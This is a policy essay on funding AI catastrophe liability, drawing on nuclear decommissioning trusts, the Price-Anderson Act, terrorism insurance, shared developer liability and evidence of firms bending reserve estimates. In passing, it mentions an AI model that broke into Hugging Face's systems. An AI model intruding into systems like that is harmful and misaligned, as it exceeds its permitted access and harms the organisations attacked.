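A coal bond pays to restore the land but not to compensate people the mine injures. American nuclear law also funds cleanup and compensation separately. Each reactor's owner builds up a trust for the certain cost of dismantling the reactor. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 arranges payment for accidents, which may never happen, and makes every reactor owner in the country share the cost of a large accident at any one plant. Neither scheme pays for what the other covers, though people often confuse them.

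| | Dismantling trusts | Price-Anderson Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the money is for | Taking a reactor apart and removing its radioactivity | Injuries, property damage and evacuation costs after an accident |
| Who pays | Each owner, for its own reactor | Insurers, then the owners of all reactors |
| When they pay | Before the reactor closes | Mostly after an accident |
| Amount | About $84 billion already in trusts | Up to about $16.3 billion for each accident |

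### A trust for each reactor

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, sets the minimum amount by a formula in its *Reporting and recordkeeping for decommissioning planning*. The formula starts with a base amount in January 1986 dollars. This is $105 million for a large pressurised-water reactor, one of the two common American types. For a smaller one with a heat output of P megawatts, it is 75 + 0.0088P million dollars, so the base amount for a 3,000-megawatt reactor is $101.4 million.

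The owner then multiplies that figure by 0.65L + 0.13E + 0.22B, where L, E and B are the current costs of labour, energy and radioactive waste burial divided by their 1986 costs. If labour and energy cost three times as much as in 1986 and burial costs 13 times as much, the multiplier is 1.95 + 0.39 + 2.86, or 5.2, and the large reactor needs $546 million. NRC's *2025 Decommissioning Funding Status Report for Operating Power Reactor Licensees* lists a similar amount, $549 million, for Vogtle Unit 3 in Georgia.

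The cleanup money must sit in an account that the owner does not control, such as a trust. An owner can deposit everything before the reactor starts or pay in gradually. Gradual payments alone are enough only if the owner can recover the cost through regulated electricity rates or a charge that customers can't avoid. Other owners must cover the unpaid part with, for example, a surety bond or a guarantee from a parent company. An AI developer would belong in this stricter group because its customers can switch to a rival.

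Owners can count on the trust's future earnings, but generally only up to 2% a year above inflation. Suppose dismantling will cost $500 million in today's money and is due in 30 years. At 2%, the trust needs $276 million now. If the NRC let the owner assume 5%, the trust would need only $116 million. But if the investments then earned 2%, the trust would grow to $210 million, and the owner would be $290 million short.

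Owners report to the NRC every two years, or every year once a reactor is within five years of closing, on how much they have saved, how much they still have to collect, and their assumptions about costs and earnings. An owner with a shortfall must correct it by the next report. In the NRC's *Summary of Staff Biennial Review and Findings of the 2025 Decommissioning Funding* (2026), the staff found no shortfall at any of the 94 operating reactors, whose trusts held about $84 billion at the end of 2024. Another 23 reactors that had begun decommissioning had $11.5 billion. One of them, Fermi 1 in Michigan, had about $24.4 million less than its remaining costs, and NRC records show that its owner covered the gap with a company guarantee.

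A new reactor has very little in its cleanup trust. Vogtle 3 had $39 million at the end of 2024, about 7% of its minimum, and the rest is supposed to come from 37 more years of payments and investment growth. If a reactor closes early, the NRC decides case by case how long the owner has to make up the shortfall.

### Is the formula high enough?

The NRC's staff acknowledge that the formula gives only "the bulk of the funds" for dismantling a plant, not the actual cost. Owners may submit their own estimate for a site if it is higher than the formula's, and some are much higher. The owner of Beaver Valley Unit 1 in Pennsylvania expects to need $921 million, while the formula gives $550 million for Unit 2 next door. The estimates for the two reactors at Diablo Canyon in California are about $1.4 billion and $1.3 billion.

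The cleanup trust for Beaver Valley 1 is expected to hold only about $415 million when the reactor closes in 2036. The NRC does not call this a shortfall, because owners can take up to 60 years to finish the cleanup and the trust keeps earning returns. At 2% a year, $415 million would grow to $921 million in about 40 years if nothing were withdrawn.

In a 2025 assessment for the NRC Office of the Inspector General, the accounting firm Crowe noted that the NRC had not updated the formula's base amounts since 1986. Crowe also compared actual spending with the owners' estimates in 62 annual reports on plants in or past decommissioning. Spending exceeded the estimate in 49 of them. In 38 of those, the owner gave a reasonable explanation, such as doing some of the work earlier than planned. Owners gave no explanation in the other 11, and in seven of those they had overspent by at least 25%.

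These comparisons test the owners' detailed estimates, not the formula, so they are only indirect evidence that the formula is too low. The NRC's own general estimate from 2022 is evidence against this, since it put the usual cost at $300 million to $400 million, less than the formula requires for any operating reactor. The estimates for individual sites are better evidence because they describe actual plants.

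NRC inspectors also found that four plants had spent $266,000 of trust money on unrelated activities. The sum is small, but Crowe found that the reports filed every two years show how much an owner has withdrawn, but not what the money was spent on.

### AI costs that a trust could cover

A developer could post a bond for post-release duties such as monitoring a retired model, keeping its logs and running a claims desk. These duties resemble dismantling a reactor because the developer knows the work will come, a contractor can quote a price for it, and payment is due after the model has stopped earning money. For the example developer's model, the work costs $20 million a year for three years, or $60 million before any allowance for overruns.

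Building up a trust slowly, as reactor owners do, would not work for a model. Suppose the developer expects to sell the model for 18 months and pays the $60 million into a trust in equal monthly amounts. If it fails after six months, the trust holds $20 million, enough for one year of work. A reactor owner has decades to make up such a gap and can leave a closed reactor standing while the trust grows, but people harmed by a model must be told without delay. The developer should therefore pay the full amount, or post a bond for it, before release.

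The assumed rate of return would matter much less than it does for reactors. Even if the whole $60 million fell due three years after the deposit, the trust would need about $57 million at 2% and $52 million at 5%. The 1986 formula is a more relevant warning, because the NRC adjusts it for prices every year but has kept the same base amounts for four decades. An AI formula with fixed base amounts could be out of date after one or two generations of models.

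### How Price-Anderson pays for an accident

Before the Price-Anderson Act, utilities were unwilling to build reactors without a limit on what an accident could cost them. The act set that limit and tied it to the insurance the industry could provide. The current amounts come from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

| Source of money | Who pays | Most it can pay per accident |
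|---|---|---|
| Insurance for the site | Private insurers | $500 million |
| Retrospective premium | Owners of the 95 reactors in the pool, up to $158 million per reactor | $15 billion |
| 5% surcharge | The same owners, up to $7.9 million per reactor | About $750 million |
| Anything more | Whoever Congress decides | No set amount |

A retrospective premium is one that reactor owners owe only after an accident. Suppose an accident does $4 billion of harm. The site's insurers pay $500 million, and the remaining $3.5 billion comes to about $37 million for each of the 95 reactors. Owners pay at most $24.7 million a year per reactor, so they would pay in two yearly instalments. If the accident used up the whole $15 billion, the payments would take about seven years. The yearly limit protects owners from a sudden large bill, but it could delay compensation for victims.

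The site insurance is cheap. A site with one reactor paid an average of about $1.1 million in 2025, or 0.2% of the $500 million limit, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Insurers might charge 6% to 10% of the limit for AI catastrophe cover. The nuclear industry's promise to pay costs its members nothing until an accident happens.

Price-Anderson also simplifies claims. Reactor owners bear all the liability for nuclear damage to the public, so victims don't have to work out which supplier made a faulty part. After a severe release of radiation, owners give up most of their legal defences. In return, they owe nothing beyond the limit. In 2024 Congress extended the NRC's authority to bring new reactors under the scheme until the end of 2065.

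The largest test so far was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers had money ready by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. They advanced living expenses to evacuated families and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. In all, they paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half the $140 million in insurance then available for the site. The last lawsuit ended in 2003.

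No accident has cost enough to trigger the payments that reactor owners share under the Price-Anderson Act. The law's history therefore shows that insurers can pay modest claims quickly, but nobody knows whether dozens of owners would keep paying for years after an accident at another company's reactor.

After Three Mile Island, the NRC began requiring owners to carry separate property insurance of at least $1.06 billion at each site to stabilise and decontaminate a reactor after an accident. An AI developer would face a similar kind of cost if it had to investigate an incident, withdraw a model and repair it in a hurry. A trust sized for an orderly retirement would be too small to cover that work.

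### Is the liability cap a subsidy?

Critics call the Price-Anderson Act's liability cap a subsidy because it spares the industry the cost of insuring against its worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which released radiation from three reactors, caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar accident at three American reactors would be capped at $47.8 billion. Congress would have to decide whether victims received more, and the act doesn't specify where the money would come from.

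Supporters answer that the scheme gives victims a secure source of compensation at little cost to taxpayers. Trout and colleagues add that it has earned the government a modest net income. That doesn't settle the argument, because a homeowner who gets free fire insurance for 60 years has received something valuable even if the house never burns down. The value of such coverage for reactors depends on the chance of a very large accident, which can't be determined from the scheme's record.

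A similar cap for AI could make developers much less careful. Suppose a law set up a $15 billion pool in which five equal developers split the cost of any accident, each paying up to $3 billion. If the law also capped their liability at that amount, a $50 billion accident would cost the example developer $3 billion instead of its whole $30 billion. With a 1% yearly chance of an accident, its expected loss from its own accidents would fall from $300 million a year to $30 million. The $200 million testing programme, which halves that chance, would then save it $15 million. Victims would be more certain of receiving $15 billion, but that is half of what they could have collected from the developer alone under strict liability.

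### The AI coalition's layered scheme

Trout and colleagues propose a layered scheme for AI catastrophes that borrows from Price-Anderson. Insurers would cover the first losses. A mutual owned by the developers, catastrophe bonds and liability shared across the industry could cover further losses, and the government would cover the rest. In return, the government could charge premiums and require security measures and disclosure. It could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of dangerous abilities, which no private tester could produce.

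CSIS describes this as a plan for about $500 million of private retention, the part of a loss that private parties bear first, and an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars. The coalition's report gives those figures only weak support. In the report, $500 million is the site insurance for nuclear plants, and the nuclear industry's shared layer is about $13 billion. The coalition labels the proportions in its diagram of an AI version illustrative. It also estimates that private markets could absorb, with strain, catastrophes in the low tens of billions, which may be the source of CSIS's figure for the pool. CSIS considers the order of the layers more important than the amounts.

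If a law adopted the CSIS figures anyway, with a $20 billion pool, private money would cover $20.5 billion of the example developer's $50 billion catastrophe, and the government would face the other $29.5 billion. The $500 million retention would be less than 2% of the developer's assets, so it could bear far more before anyone else paid.

CSIS wants Congress to prepare the federal layer now and activate it in stages. The law would have to define which failures count, how large the losses must be and which official decides. CSIS also wants a national incident database first, because Congress can't set the amounts sensibly without data on losses.

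### Making developers cover one another

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes uncapped liability for the company at fault. If that company ran out of money, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, modelled this on state guaranty associations, through which insurers pay the claims of an insurer that has failed.

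Suppose there are five developers like the example developer, each with $30 billion and a 1% yearly chance of causing $50 billion of harm. If one causes the accident, it pays $30 billion and the other four pay $5 billion each, so victims receive everything they are owed. Each developer expects to lose $300 million a year from its own accidents and $200 million from its rivals', so together the five face the full expected harm.

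The scheme gives developers a reason to cooperate. A developer that runs the $200 million testing programme alone saves only $150 million. If all five agree to run it, each saves $150 million on its own accidents and $100 million on its rivals', which is more than the programme costs. But a developer that secretly dropped out would save $200 million and lose only $150 million, so the developers would need to inspect one another.

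Friedman expects developers to monitor one another. They would have no legal duty to do so, but each of the four would expect to lose $50 million a year from the example developer's accidents, enough to justify hiring people to watch it. Developers could also share safety tools, agree on audits or insure one another, as many large American law firms do. Developers know more than regulators and can act faster. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably be legal under antitrust law, but would write an exemption into the statute to be sure.

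A developer might also use an inspection to learn a rival's trade secrets or delay its release. Since every developer would pay if victims won a very large judgment, the whole industry would gain from keeping evidence of harm out of court. A public regulator would therefore need to see what the developers found out about one another.

### What careful developers would pay

A careful developer would still have to pay for a careless rival's accident. Friedman would reduce this unfairness by basing each developer's share on its risk. Risk-based shares could also give developers a reason to stay in the testing agreement. If only four of the five developers ran the programme, the fifth would be twice as risky as each of the others, and its share of a rival's unpaid damages would be 40% instead of 25%. That would cost it an extra $60 million a year, on top of the $150 million it would lose by leaving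 its own risk high. Skipping the programme would therefore cost it $210 million and save it $200 million.

The calculation works only if the formula takes testing into account. Friedman suggests estimating riskiness from computing power, model size and revenue from AI products, none of which would change when a developer ran the programme. Two developers of the same size would owe the same share even if only one of them tested its models, and the fifth developer in the example would again save money by skipping the programme. A formula based on size would still discourage developers from growing too fast, but it would not reward them for taking care.

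Smaller developers would be harder to include in a shared pool. A start-up with $1 billion couldn't pay a $5 billion share, and trying to might bankrupt it. Price-Anderson leaves reactors below 100 megawatts of electric capacity out of its pool. Their owners buy between $4.5 million and $74 million of insurance, and the government pays for damages beyond that, up to a total of $560 million. The exemption makes sense for reactors because small ones hold less radioactive material, but a small company's model can be just as dangerous as a large company's. Shares based on revenue would let start-ups join the pool without owing more than they could pay.

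Sharing costs can also cause moral hazard. Friedman's main protection against this is to make the company at fault use up its own money before the others pay. Its incentives then stay as they are now, since it can already lose no more than it has. Friedman is less sure that bankrupting an AI developer is always wise, because the developer might be close to an important safety discovery, or less scrupulous companies might acquire its staff and technology. The law could let the others start paying earlier, but treat the payments as loans that the company at fault must repay. Without repayment, a pool that started paying at $10 billion would cut the example developer's own expected loss to $100 million a year, and the testing programme would save it only $50 million.

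The scheme also depends on the underlying liability law. If victims can't prove that any developer was at fault, there are no unpaid damages to share.

### Where the comparison with reactors fails

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) compares several industries and finds nuclear power the closest parallel to frontier AI. It acknowledges that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear than those of a nuclear accident. These differences also affect whether a shared pool could pay.

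Price-Anderson spreads the cost of an accident over 95 reactors, so each owner pays at most about $166 million per reactor. To raise the same $15.8 billion, five AI developers would have to pay $3.2 billion each. A flaw shared by their models could make several fail at once, so the companies that were supposed to cover one another might all need help. Even if only one model failed, investors might sell shares in every developer just as payments came due.

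Every reactor needs an NRC licence, so an owner can't run one without joining the shared liability pool. American law requires no licence to release an AI model, so a developer could refuse to join a similar pool and keep selling unless the law made membership a condition of access to the American market. Even then, a foreign group that published its model's weights could ignore the rule.

A reactor is a fixed building with a known owner, and investigators can trace a release of radiation to it. Model failures can affect thousands of users in different countries at once. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) describes a South-East Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American open-source model. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, a local court can deal with the company, but the American developer's responsibility is unsettled. Hugging Face could not even identify the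 model that had broken into its systems.

Trout and colleagues suggest that the law could allow victims of a given class of harm to sue only one designated company, as Price-Anderson does. That company could still recover money from others that were partly responsible. This would help once the model that caused the harm was known, but a victim who didn't know which developer to sue would benefit only if the whole pool paid for accidents whose source nobody could identify.

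Governments have reasons to share the risk of nuclear accidents because reactors supply electricity. Tran questions whether taxpayers should do the same for private AI, which doesn't clearly provide a public good the way vaccines or renewable energy do. Public money is easier to justify for compensating victims than for protecting developers. A government could promise to compensate people injured in a catastrophe and still require the developers to repay the money over time.

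### What terrorism insurance shows about a federal backstop

The federal government already backs private insurance against terrorism. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers quickly excluded terrorism from their policies. Many bank loans required terrorism cover, so airlines stopped flying and builders halted major projects. Of the roughly $150 billion the attacks cost, Trout and colleagues attribute only about $56 billion to deaths and destroyed property. They attribute most of the rest to a "fear factor" and think the loss of insurance added to the losses. Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002, and insurers began to offer cover again.

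Trout and colleagues fear a similar withdrawal after an AI disaster but do not recommend copying the terrorism scheme. They call it a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has caused moral hazard. Suppose an insurer sells the example developer $2 billion of catastrophe cover, and the government promises to pay half of any claim free of charge. The insurer's expected payout falls from $20 million a year to $10 million. If the developer then halves its risk, the insurer saves $5 million a year instead of $10 million, so it has less reason to inspect the developer or offer it a discount.

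A free federal guarantee would probably do more to discourage care in AI than in terrorism insurance. The owner of an office tower can improve its security but has little influence over whether terrorists attack, while an AI developer decides what to train, how to test it and when to release it. CSIS, which also prefers Price-Anderson's layers, argues that an AI backstop would cost nothing if no catastrophe occurred. The government would make no payments in that case, but the guarantee could still encourage developers to take more risk. The government should charge for the guarantee and start paying only after the developer and the industry have paid large sums themselves.

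The terrorism scheme also collects information that an AI scheme would need. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers what it would cost them. Since 2017, insurers that earn at least $10 million from the relevant kinds of cover have had to answer, and at least 90% do. In the 2026 exercise, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over several data centres, according to AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*. The Treasury could ask the same insurers what they would lose if a widely used AI model failed for all its customers on the same day.

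## How firms can bend the estimates, and how it shows

An insurer's premium, the size of a trust and a developer's share of an industry pool all depend on an estimate of harm. The developer will usually supply most of the numbers because it knows more about its models than anyone else. It can gain by overstating or understating them.

A company that reserves too little looks more profitable and safer than it is. Its shares may sell for more, lenders may charge it less, and regulators have less reason to step in. If a law bases the size of a set-aside fund on the estimate, a low estimate also frees cash. The example developer gives up $30 million a year for every $500 million it must keep in government bonds.

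A company can save profit from a good year for a bad one by reserving too much. It records a larger expense than it needs to while profits are high, then cancels part of the liability when profits disappoint, and the cancelled amount counts as income. Accountants call this a cookie-jar reserve. Investors see steady growth and don't notice that the business has become less reliable.

Firms have limited room for either habit in their published accounts, because ASC 450 excludes accidents that haven't happened. They can bend only their figures for warranties, pending suits and harm already done. A developer's estimate for an insurer or regulator would also cover future accidents, and hardly any records exist that could contradict it.

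### Warranties and insurance claims

Since 2003 American companies have had to publish how much they add to their warranty reserves and how much they pay out. *Warranty Reserve* (Cohen, Darrough and colleagues, 2011) used these figures to test whether managers trim warranty costs to reach a profit target. Its 2008 draft used 4,521 quarterly reports from 600 manufacturers between 2003 and 2006.

One study found that companies that had only just avoided a quarterly loss recorded lower warranty costs, relative to sales, than others in their industries. So did companies whose profit had risen only slightly since the same quarter a year before. The study included profits or increases of no more than 0.0125% of total assets, which is $125,000 for a company with $1 billion of assets. For the median company in the sample, warranty costs equalled about 13% of net profit or loss, so recording slightly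 lower costs could turn a small loss into a small profit.

The evidence is moderate. Both results only just pass the usual test of statistical significance, and companies that narrowly met analysts' forecasts showed no such pattern. The pattern was also absent when the researchers compared each company with its own figures from a year earlier, perhaps because managers had already skewed those figures. The study also gives little support to the cookie-jar explanation, in which managers record extra costs to save up for bad times. If that were happening, companies with unusually high warranty costs should have done worse afterwards, but they grew faster. Investors seem to have noticed the understatement, since they marked down the suspect companies' shares by more for each dollar of warranty liability.

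Insurers provide better evidence because American regulators make them re-estimate each year's claims for up to ten years afterwards. Researchers can compare the first estimate with the later one and see how far off each insurer was, and in which direction. *Optimistic Reporting in the Property-Casualty Insurance Industry* (Petroni, 1992) found that financially weak insurers set their claim reserves too low compared with other insurers, and that those close to attracting regulators' attention did so even more.

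Regulators screen insurers with about a dozen financial ratios and look more closely at any company that falls outside the usual range on four or more. Gaver and Paterson (2004), in *Do insurers manipulate loss reserves to mask solvency problems?*, studied the companies that would have fallen outside the range on at least four ratios if their reserves had been accurate. Almost two-thirds of them had adjusted their reserves enough to report fewer than four ratios outside the range.

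It is less clear whether those insurers under-reserved in order to pass the tests. Eastman (2017), in *Three Essays on Insurer Loss Reserve Errors*, points out that lower reserves improve eight of the twelve ratios, so an insurer that under-reserves for any reason will pass more of them. Grace and Leverty (2012), in *Property-Liability Insurer Reserve Error*, considered more motives and confirmed that weak insurers under-reserve, but doubted that they do it to escape supervision. Motive would matter to a regulator of AI developers too, because removing a threshold won't stop weak firms if they understate their liabilities under any rules.

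Grace and Leverty also found insurers reserving too much, either to reduce their taxes or to persuade regulators who hold prices down that claims were costly. Tax and capital rules favour some kinds of insurance over others, and *How do insurance companies manage reserves?* (Goh, Kamiya and Lou, 2025) found that insurers with more to gain from these rules spread their errors across business lines accordingly. An insurer's total reserve can therefore look reasonable even when the reserves for individual lines are wrong.

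Executives' pay may also affect reserves. Eastman reviews studies in which executives holding more restricted stock tended to set aside too little, and finds in his own data that reserves vary with executives' pay only at insurers owned by shareholders. AI developers also pay their staff heavily in shares.

Understated reserves were the main cause of financial failure among American property and casualty insurers between 1969 and 2014, according to the reinsurance broker JLT Re (Carrier Management, 2016).

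### Three enforcement cases

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American companies' accounts, has punished both late recording and hidden surpluses. In one case the drug company Mylan had classified its EpiPen, an injector for severe allergic reactions, as a generic drug, which cut the rebates it owed to Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. In its 2019 complaint, the SEC alleged this sequence of events:

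| Date | What happened | What Mylan told investors about the loss |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Medicaid officials told Mylan that the classification was wrong | Nothing |
| November 2014 | The Justice Department sent a subpoena | Nothing |
| October 2015 | Mylan estimated damages of $12 million to $42 million for a single quarter | Nothing |
| June 2016 | Mylan estimated $114 million to $260 million for 2015 alone, before any tripling | Nothing |
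| 29 July 2016 | Mylan offered $50 million to settle | Nothing |
| 9 August 2016 | Mylan filed its quarterly report | Nothing |
| 7 October 2016 | Mylan announced a $465 million settlement | The full amount |

The SEC thought Mylan should have disclosed the possible loss starting with its report for the third quarter of 2015, and recorded a loss in its August 2016 report. Mylan's settlement offer eleven days before the August report would normally have been enough to set the minimum loss at $50 million. Mylan agreed to pay $30 million to settle the charges (SEC, *Mylan to Pay $30 Million for Disclosure and Accounting Failure*, 2019).

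The complaint also alleges that some of the finance staff who assessed the loss did not know about important developments in the investigation. An AI developer could unintentionally repeat that failure if its safety researchers learned of an injury but its accountants did not.

Healthcare Services Group, which cleans and caters for healthcare facilities, was late in recording losses from private lawsuits in 2014 and 2015. As a result, its earnings per share matched analysts' forecasts to the penny or came close for several quarters. The SEC (2021) found the case by using data analysis to look for signs of managed earnings in companies' accounts. The company paid $6 million, and its former finance chief paid $50,000 and accepted a suspension from practising before the SEC as an accountant. Both settled without admitting or denying the findings (Savarese and Carlin, 2021, *SEC Maintains Focus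 on Contingent Liabilities*).

Dell, the computer maker, did the opposite. According to the SEC's 2010 complaint, Dell's division for Europe, the Middle East and Africa was about to beat its profit projection by a wide margin in the quarter ending in January 2004, and its finance team moved $16 million of the surplus into reserve accounts. The next quarter, the division was struggling to reach its target. Dell's finance chief told the division's finance director to find out what a colleague had "socked away", and the director released the $16 million.

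| Operating income of the division | Quarter to January 2004 | Next quarter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Dell reported it | $192 million | About $198 million | +3.1% |
| Without the hidden reserve | $208 million | About $182 million | −12.5% |

The division thus reported its eighth rise in a row. Dell's $100 million penalty, which the SEC announced in July 2010, covered both the hidden reserves and Dell's failure to disclose large payments from the chip maker Intel.

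Dell's bookkeeping left traces that an auditor could look for. The same division had released $10.8 million in large, round-number entries the day before it closed its books for an earlier quarter, then reversed them twelve days later. Staff kept lists of surplus reserves, which they called "cushions". Dell's own investigation found that most improper adjustments came in the few days after a quarter ended, when the company was compiling its results.

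### How an AI developer could lower its figure

So far the evidence comes from other industries, but the way AI developers would build their estimates suggests at least five levers.

| Lever | Effect on the estimate | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Define an incident narrowly | Fewer claims and failures count | Complaints stay level while incidents drop on the day the definition changes |
| Start a new claims history for each model version | Late claims against older versions drop out of the forecast | Version names change more often than the models' behaviour does |
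| Choose favourable evaluations | The predicted failure rate falls | Actual failures keep exceeding the predicted number |
| Settle in secret | Outsiders can't learn what a claim costs | Suits end without a judgment while legal spending and cash payments rise |
| Move liability to customers or subsidiaries | The developer's share of the harm falls | Contract terms or ownership change, but the total harm doesn't |

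A definition that sounds sensible can exclude a lot. For example, a developer might count an incident only if a released model caused it. That rule would probably leave out the break-in at Hugging Face, because one of the OpenAI models involved was unreleased and still being tested.

A developer can lower its estimate by declaring its new models too different from earlier ones to compare. The chain-ladder forecast for the example developer's newest models is 102 claims, of which 29 have arrived. Counting only those 29 leaves out 73 claims, or about $18 million at $250,000 each. The developer may be right about the difference, since models change quickly. But if it believed this, it would be as willing to start a new claims history after a good year as after a bad one.

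A developer that bases its estimate partly on evaluations can choose which tests to run and how much weight to give them. The credibility-weighted estimate of 380 claims put 40% of the weight on the 500 claims received and 60% on the 300 that tests predicted. If the developer dropped the hardest tests and the prediction fell to 200, the estimate would be 0.4 × 500 + 0.6 × 200, or 320. It could also get 320 by keeping the tests and cutting the weight on real claims to 10%. An outsider who saw only the final figure couldn't tell which change the developer had made, or whether it had made either.

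Confidential settlements, like Character.AI's with bereaved families, mostly make other people's estimates less accurate, because the developer's auditor can still see the payments. A regulator that wants severity data therefore needs access to the amounts, though it doesn't have to publish the names.

Shifting liability is often lawful and may permanently lower the developer's legal costs. When a contract caps what a customer can recover, the developer's lower estimate is accurate, and it misleads only if someone reads it as a measure of harm. A regulator can avoid this mistake by asking for both the total harm and the part the developer expects to pay, and tracking the difference.

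### From $900 million to $400 million

The example developer expects to lose $900 million a year. Suppose its finance chief wants a smaller number and changes two assumptions.

| Kind of loss | Original estimate | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Routine claims | 400 × $250,000 = $100 million | $100 million |
| Large suits | 2 × $150 million = $300 million | 2 × $100 million = $200 million |
| Catastrophe | 1% × $50 billion = $500 million | 0.2% × $50 billion = $100 million |
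| Total | $900 million | $400 million |

A developer can lower its estimates with defensible assumptions even when neither the model nor the harm it might do has changed. For example, it might have paid for six large lawsuits, costing $50 million, $80 million, $100 million, $120 million, $150 million and $400 million, an average of $150 million. If it excludes the last as an outlier, the average falls to $100 million. For a catastrophe with an estimated probability of 1%, it might assume that its new safeguards would stop 60% of such accidents and that cloud providers would stop half of the rest. Neither assumption looks outrageous, but together they cut the estimate to 0.2% (1% × 0.4 × 0.5).

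The smaller change is easier to catch. If the developer keeps facing two large suits a year, at an average of $150 million each, it will have paid about $1.5 billion after five years, against a forecast of $1 billion. A regulator could also ask why the developer left the $400 million suit out of the average.

A regulator can't check the larger change against experience, because it would take about 300 years without a catastrophe to rule out a 1% annual chance with 95% confidence. The regulator would have to examine the two assumptions instead, for instance by asking to see the tests in which the safeguards stopped 60% of simulated accidents, and checking whether the cloud provider agrees that it would catch half of the rest.

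The bent estimate would also lower the minimum fee, from $200 million a year to $40 million, for guaranteeing the $20 billion that the developer couldn't pay. It would make the $200 million testing programme appear to prevent only $50 million of expected harm a year instead of $250 million, and an executive who believed the lower figure would cancel the programme.

### Why lawyers prefer a vague estimate

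During discovery in an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. A precise estimate of harm would be very useful to the people suing.

One test of carelessness, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, is whether a precaution would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. Suppose the example developer skips the testing programme and a catastrophe follows. If the developer recorded a yearly risk of 1%, the victims can show that it declined to spend $200 million to prevent $250 million of expected harm. If it recorded 0.2%, the same decision looks prudent. If it recorded no figure, the victims must pay an expert to produce one and then defend it in court. A written estimate could also support punitive damages by showing that the developer knew of the danger and went ahead.

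Mylan's case shows another way a company's estimates can be used against it. The SEC used the damages estimates that Mylan had given the Justice Department as evidence that the company could have estimated its loss and told investors. Having no estimate can help a company both because it need not record a loss that it can't reasonably estimate and because there are no figures to use against it. But this protection is limited, because the SEC judged Mylan by what it could have estimated.

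A reserve for a single case can also reveal what the company expects to pay. Dell (2010) announced in June 2010 that it had reserved $100 million for a possible settlement with the SEC, and in July it settled for that amount. The two sides may already have been close to agreement in June, but if a developer published such a figure early in a dispute, the plaintiffs would start negotiating from it.

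The law already lets companies keep some estimates private. American courts generally protect the opinions that lawyers form while preparing for a lawsuit. In *Simon v. G.D. Searle* (1987), a case about a contraceptive device, a federal appeals court extended that protection to a drug company's reserves for individual cases, but not to documents showing its total reserves, which it had prepared for business planning. By that reasoning, a developer's estimate for one family's suit would be fairly safe from disclosure, but its estimate for a catastrophe, which isn't tied to any lawsuit, probably would not be. International accounting rules also let a company, in extremely rare cases, withhold details that would seriously prejudice its position in a dispute.

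A legislature that required developers to estimate future harm could also bar plaintiffs from using the filed estimate as proof of fault. Federal law similarly keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's report on a crash out of damages suits, but lets both sides use the facts its investigators gathered. For AI, the law would protect only the estimate, and the test results, logs and incident reports behind it would remain usable as evidence. Without that limit, a developer could hide its most damaging findings by putting them in the protected document.

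Alternatively, a regulator could calculate the figure from data that the developer supplies, so that it would not be the developer's own admission. Or developers could file their estimates in confidence and publish only totals, but this would make under-reserving harder to study. Records of insurers' estimates and later corrections allowed researchers to discover that weak insurers under-reserve. If developers' estimates were published only after most of the claims had closed, plaintiffs would gain little from them, and researchers could still study them, though some years late.

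### Checking the estimate against payments, rivals and outsiders

The cheapest check is to compare old estimates with what the company went on to pay. Eastman gives the standard measure for insurers:

error = first estimate of a year's losses − estimate of the same losses some years later

A negative error means the company reserved too little. Suppose the example developer estimates at the end of 2027 that harm its models did that year will cost $400 million. By 2032, with nearly all the claims in, the estimate has risen to $520 million. The error is −$120 million, or 30% of the first estimate. Researchers usually divide the error by the company's total assets, but for this developer that would give 0.4% and make a large error look trivial.

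Several misses in a row in the same direction are stronger evidence of bias than a single miss. If honest estimates were as likely to be too high as too low, five shortfalls in a row would happen by chance about 3% of the time. The true chance is probably lower, because a few very expensive years raise the average, so an honest estimate of the average should be too high in most years. An outside event such as a court ruling can still make several years' estimates too low at once, so a regulator should ask for an explanation before assuming bad faith.

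Even a persistent error may not be deliberate. In *Warranty Provisions*, Becker and Schölzel (2025) used machine-learning models to estimate a large European manufacturer's warranty costs, and the models were consistently more accurate than the company's experts. The experts' main mistakes were grouping different obligations together and relying too heavily on past costs. Interviews suggested that the company kept its method partly because auditors preferred it not to change. An AI developer that used last year's cost per claim for a much more capable model would also be relying too heavily on past costs.

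Comparing a company with its rivals can reveal manipulation that isn't visible in its own history. In the study of warranties, the suspect companies stood out only against others in their industry. A regulator could compare AI developers' reserves per billion requests, after requiring them all to define an incident the same way. A developer with half its rivals' figure might have safer models, different customers or a manipulated estimate, and it should be able to say which. Sudden jumps are also worth questioning, though Warranty Week (2023), a trade publication, warns that mergers and other harmless events can change a company's warranty figures.

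Rivals can also make the same mistakes. *Ignorance of Crowds* (2022), a study of American insurers' reserves, finds that the industry's first estimates for major kinds of commercial insurance vary much less from year to year than the final results a decade later. Insurers as a group apparently estimate close to the average and miss both good and bad years. If the few frontier developers all relied on the same benchmark or consultant, their close agreement would be weak evidence that any of them was right.

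An outside estimator helps if it has both skill and power. Eastman reviews research finding that insurers audited by one of the biggest firms had no more accurate reserves than other insurers. In later work, the biggest audit firms limited the errors better when they also used actuaries from a big firm. Another study found that auditors were harder, not easier, on the clients that paid them most when those clients were financially weak. This is somewhat reassuring about auditors the company pays, but they still have to understand the risk, and few people can yet judge both actuarial methods and AI evaluations.

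Regulators' own examinations seem to work better. Syracuse University's *The Effect of External Monitoring on Conservative Financial Reporting* (2022) describes research in which insurers reported much more conservatively in the year of an examination and the two years after. Reddic, one of the researchers, explains that a regulator, unlike an accounting firm, "can suspend or revoke a company's license and shut it down". AI developers in the United States have no general licence that a regulator could revoke, so an examiner would need some other sanction, such as blocking the release of the next model.

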